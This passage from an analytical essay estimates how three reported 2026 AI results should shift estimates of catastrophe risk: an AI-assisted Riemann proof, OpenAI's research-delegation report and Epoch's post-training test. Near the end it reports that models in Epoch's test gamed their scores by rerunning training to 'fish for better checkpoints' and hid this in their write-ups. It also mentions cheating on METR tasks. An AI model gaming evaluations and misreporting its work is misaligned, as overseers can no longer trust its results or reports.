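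The calculation also needs the probability of acceleration if an AI catastrophe is coming by 2100 and the probability if none is. The middle figures below are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk by 2100 at 5% overall and 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid, which implies a ratio of about 2.1. A skeptic might think AI is about equally dangerous at any speed, while a worried reader might think most catastrophes would come from AI improving itself faster than people can respond.

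| | Skeptic | Middle | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceleration if a catastrophe is coming | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of acceleration if not | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Most that news about pace can multiply the odds by | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Range open to someone who starts at 10% | 9.4% to 11.8% | 6.0% to 18.2% | 2.7% to 30.8% |

The last two rows apply the ceiling. Even proof that progress is accelerating would take someone with the middle figures from 10% to only 18.2%, and proof that it isn't would take them to 6.0%. If a result has a ratio of $L$ for acceleration, the chain formula gives its ratio for catastrophe on the middle figures as

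$$\frac{1 + 0.6(L-1)}{1 + 0.3(L-1)}$$

### The Riemann proof

Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, after patiently guiding an unreleased Anthropic model through the search. Several programs have checked every step, so the report is nearly as strong evidence as the achievement itself. The remaining step is to judge how likely it was, as of November 19, that such a proof would arrive by the end of the year.

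Forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Assuming a constant yearly chance and a 50% chance of a proof by then, the chance of one in the last six weeks of 2026 was less than 1%. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

AI had solved harder and harder problems in the six months before Alpöge's announcement. OpenAI resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier-Stokes problem in September, then released more than 700 results at once in October. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that one of these concerned a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström still found Alpöge's announcement a huge surprise. By November AI had also proved that the zeros covered by the hypothesis lie at most 3/8 away from the line on which it places them. Mathematicians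 had long known that the distance was less than 1/2. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years off, and he advised against being sure of such things anymore.

Both hypotheses about the pace of progress must be consistent with these earlier proofs. A reader on November 19 already knew that AI was very good at mathematics. Whether the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in the next six weeks depended mostly on how close it was to a solution and whether somebody like Alpöge was working on it, and much less on whether AI progress overall would speed up by 2028. The middle figures are therefore 4% if progress accelerates and 2% if it is steady.

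The skeptic's figures are closer together because the skeptic, like Marcus, thinks success in mathematics is weak evidence about other fields. The worried reader agrees with Yudkowsky that the same methods should make AI better at AI research.

| Figures | Chance of the proof if progress accelerates | If steady | Ratio for acceleration | Ratio for catastrophe | From 1% | From 10% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
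| Skeptic | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 40.2% |
| Middle | 4% | 2% | 2 | 1.23 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 45.1% |
| Worried | 10% | 2% | 5 | 2.33 | 2.3% | 20.6% | 60.9% |

The 2% is the least certain number in the middle row. If it were 0.5%, the ratio for catastrophe would be 1.68, and if it were 3.5%, the ratio would be 1.04. Few people can tell by introspection whether they think something has a 0.5% chance or a 3.5% chance, so anyone who derives a precise update from a very surprising event is being overconfident.

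The 2% estimate may be too low. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready. If it holds up, people were already close to a proof, and AI was more likely to find one even if progress was steady.

Someone who ignored AI mathematics until November 20 should react more strongly, because they learn of the whole run of results at once. In April they might have given the proof a 0.5% chance of arriving in 2026 if progress accelerates and a 0.05% chance if it is steady. The proof is then 10 times as likely under accelerating progress, which makes it 1.7 times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and raises a 10% estimate of catastrophe to 16%. People who followed each announcement should have made part of this update before November.

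The middle ratio is close to 1.2, the factor by which the skeptics in the 2023 project said a famous AI proof would multiply their risk estimates. The concerned group's medians fell slightly. This calculation can't produce a fall, because in it the proof affects risk only by making acceleration more likely. Someone who agrees with Snider that Claude's good behavior during the work was reassuring would need to account for that separately.

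Even the worried reader's figures raise the estimated risk of catastrophe only from 10% to about 21%. Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof changes everything. That may be true of mathematics, but these figures don't support it for the risk of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Two days before Alpöge's announcement, the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how much its own agents help with AI research. It drew less notice than the proof, although it bears more directly on whether AI can speed up the development of AI. OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the research tasks that staff delegate to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

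| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers allow a rough check on the pace. In March the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds. By October the odds had grown 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. This is roughly what would be expected if agents could handle tasks about three times as long as in March with the same rate of success.

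METR's time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year until early 2026. At that rate, task length would have grown about twofold in those seven months. Doubling every four months, the rate Kokotajlo adopted in April, would give 3.4-fold growth. OpenAI's figures look closer to the faster rate.

Part of the rise may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Delegating more checks and less inference code would raise the average success rate even if the agents had not improved.

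The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours was not very surprising. METR had estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate counted detected cheating as failure. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Real research is messier than METR's tests, so a success rate below half on these shorter tasks is believable.

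Other companies' figures had also prepared readers for the report. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic had estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after a general instruction, with people supervising. METR's assessment of Anthropic had come out on November 5.

The middle figures are a 60% chance of a report at least this strong if progress is accelerating and 20% if it is steady. If progress is accelerating, agents probably have to become good at research tasks, but OpenAI might have measured or published something else. If progress is steady, success rates would still have risen, but they probably wouldn't have doubled unless some of the tasks were easier. The skeptic thinks the change in tasks and the company's choice of what to publish could easily explain the reported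 results. The worried reader thinks accelerating progress would almost certainly have produced them.

| Figures | Chance of the report if progress accelerates | If steady | Ratio for acceleration | Ratio for catastrophe | From 1% | From 10% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 40.3% |
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.38 | 1.4% | 13.3% | 47.8% |
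| Worried | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2.13 | 2.1% | 19.1% | 58.6% |

A reader who already thinks doubling every four months is the steady pace should raise the middle figure from 20% to perhaps 40%. The ratio for catastrophe then falls to 1.13, which is lower than the ratio for the Riemann proof.

Agents can also finish delegated tasks without having good ideas. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A larger share of ideas from agents in the next such report would be stronger evidence of acceleration than a rise from 46% to 60%.

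The AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard raised their risk estimate by a factor of 1.42 for moderately higher capability than expected. The middle figure for the OpenAI report, 1.38, is almost as large, which suggests it is, if anything, too high for one company's account of its own tools.

### A training method that two models couldn't invent

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that is evidence in the other direction. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no internet access, and asked each to invent a new way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

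GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

People who followed the field had good reason to expect this. In July OpenAI had judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The same month, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026).

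Failure was therefore likely under both hypotheses, with a middle estimate of 75% if progress accelerates and 90% if it is steady. The 75% is high because the pace has until the end of 2028 to double, so later models have plenty of time to succeed. A single task can also be misleading. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable came up with new ideas for training a small image-recognition system quickly, while two earlier models mostly adjusted existing settings.

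| Figures | Chance of failure if progress accelerates | If steady | Ratio for acceleration | Ratio for catastrophe | From 1% | From 10% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.975 | 0.98% | 9.8% | 39.4% |
| Middle | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95% | 9.5% | 38.7% |
| Worried | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97% | 9.7% | 39.2% |

The failure barely changes the risk estimate of either the skeptic or the worried reader. The skeptic takes it as fairly strong evidence against acceleration but thinks acceleration hardly affects the risk. The worried reader thinks acceleration affects the risk enormously but expected these models to fail, so they learned little from it.

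Success would have changed the estimate more than failure did. On the middle figures, success had a 25% chance with acceleration and a 10% chance without, and it would have raised a 10% estimate to 12.7%. The reader gave success only about a 15% chance, so the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by probability, is still 10%.

Newer models did better but also fell short of SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. This slightly strengthens the case for steady progress, because it suggests that AI systems struggle both to invent research ideas and to carry them out. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

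The chain also leaves out how both models behaved in the test, where they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

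Such behavior bears on how dangerous advanced AI would be, however quickly it arrives. It wasn't very surprising, since researchers had already published many examples of AI agents cheating. Suppose a reader thinks the cheating was 95% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 90% likely if not. The ratio is then about 1.06, which exactly cancels the middle reader's reduction from the failed capability test and leaves the estimate at 10%.

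### Which input matters most

The three results can be combined if they are independent once someone knows whether progress will accelerate. On the middle figures their ratios for acceleration multiply to 2 × 3 × 0.83 = 5, and the chain turns this into 1.55 for catastrophe. Readers who start at 1%, 10% and 40% move to 1.5%, 14.7% and 50.7%. (This leaves out the misleading write-ups. Multiplying the three separate ratios for catastrophe would give 1.60, which counts some of the evidence twice.)

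For a reader who starts at 10%, here is the combined estimate when one set of inputs changes at a time:

| What changes from the middle figures | Skeptic's figures | Middle | Worried reader's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the likelihoods of the three results | 9.5% | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Only the link from pace to catastrophe | 10.9% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| Both | 9.9% | 14.7% | 27.1% |

How much the risk estimate changes depends most on how strongly a reader connects faster progress to catastrophe. For these three results, that connection matters only modestly more than the likelihoods the reader assigns, but the gap would grow as evidence about pace accumulates. Once a reader is sure that progress is accelerating, the estimate depends only on that connection, not on the likelihoods. The likelihoods matter more for whether the estimate rises or falls. The skeptic's estimate falls slightly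 after all three results because the skeptic finds Epoch's test more informative than the two impressive successes together.

### Does fame track the evidence?

The proof reached general news audiences around the world, in stories such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). OpenAI's report and Epoch's test mostly interested people who already follow AI. If fame were a good guide, the proof should have changed risk estimates the most and Epoch's test the least.

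That order is right on the worried reader's figures, but on the middle figures OpenAI's report is somewhat stronger evidence than the proof. On the skeptic's figures the order is reversed, although all three results are weak evidence. The gap between the proof and the OpenAI report is small enough that a different judgment about either could close it.

The Riemann hypothesis was famous because mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years and because so much depends on it. Neither fact makes an AI proof much more likely in a world where AI progress is about to double in speed than in one where it isn't. But fame does make the proof better evidence in two ways. People had named the problem in advance, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and so many cared about the answer that independent mathematicians checked the proof within a day. The 46% figure, by contrast, rests on OpenAI's own estimates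 of work that outsiders can't see.
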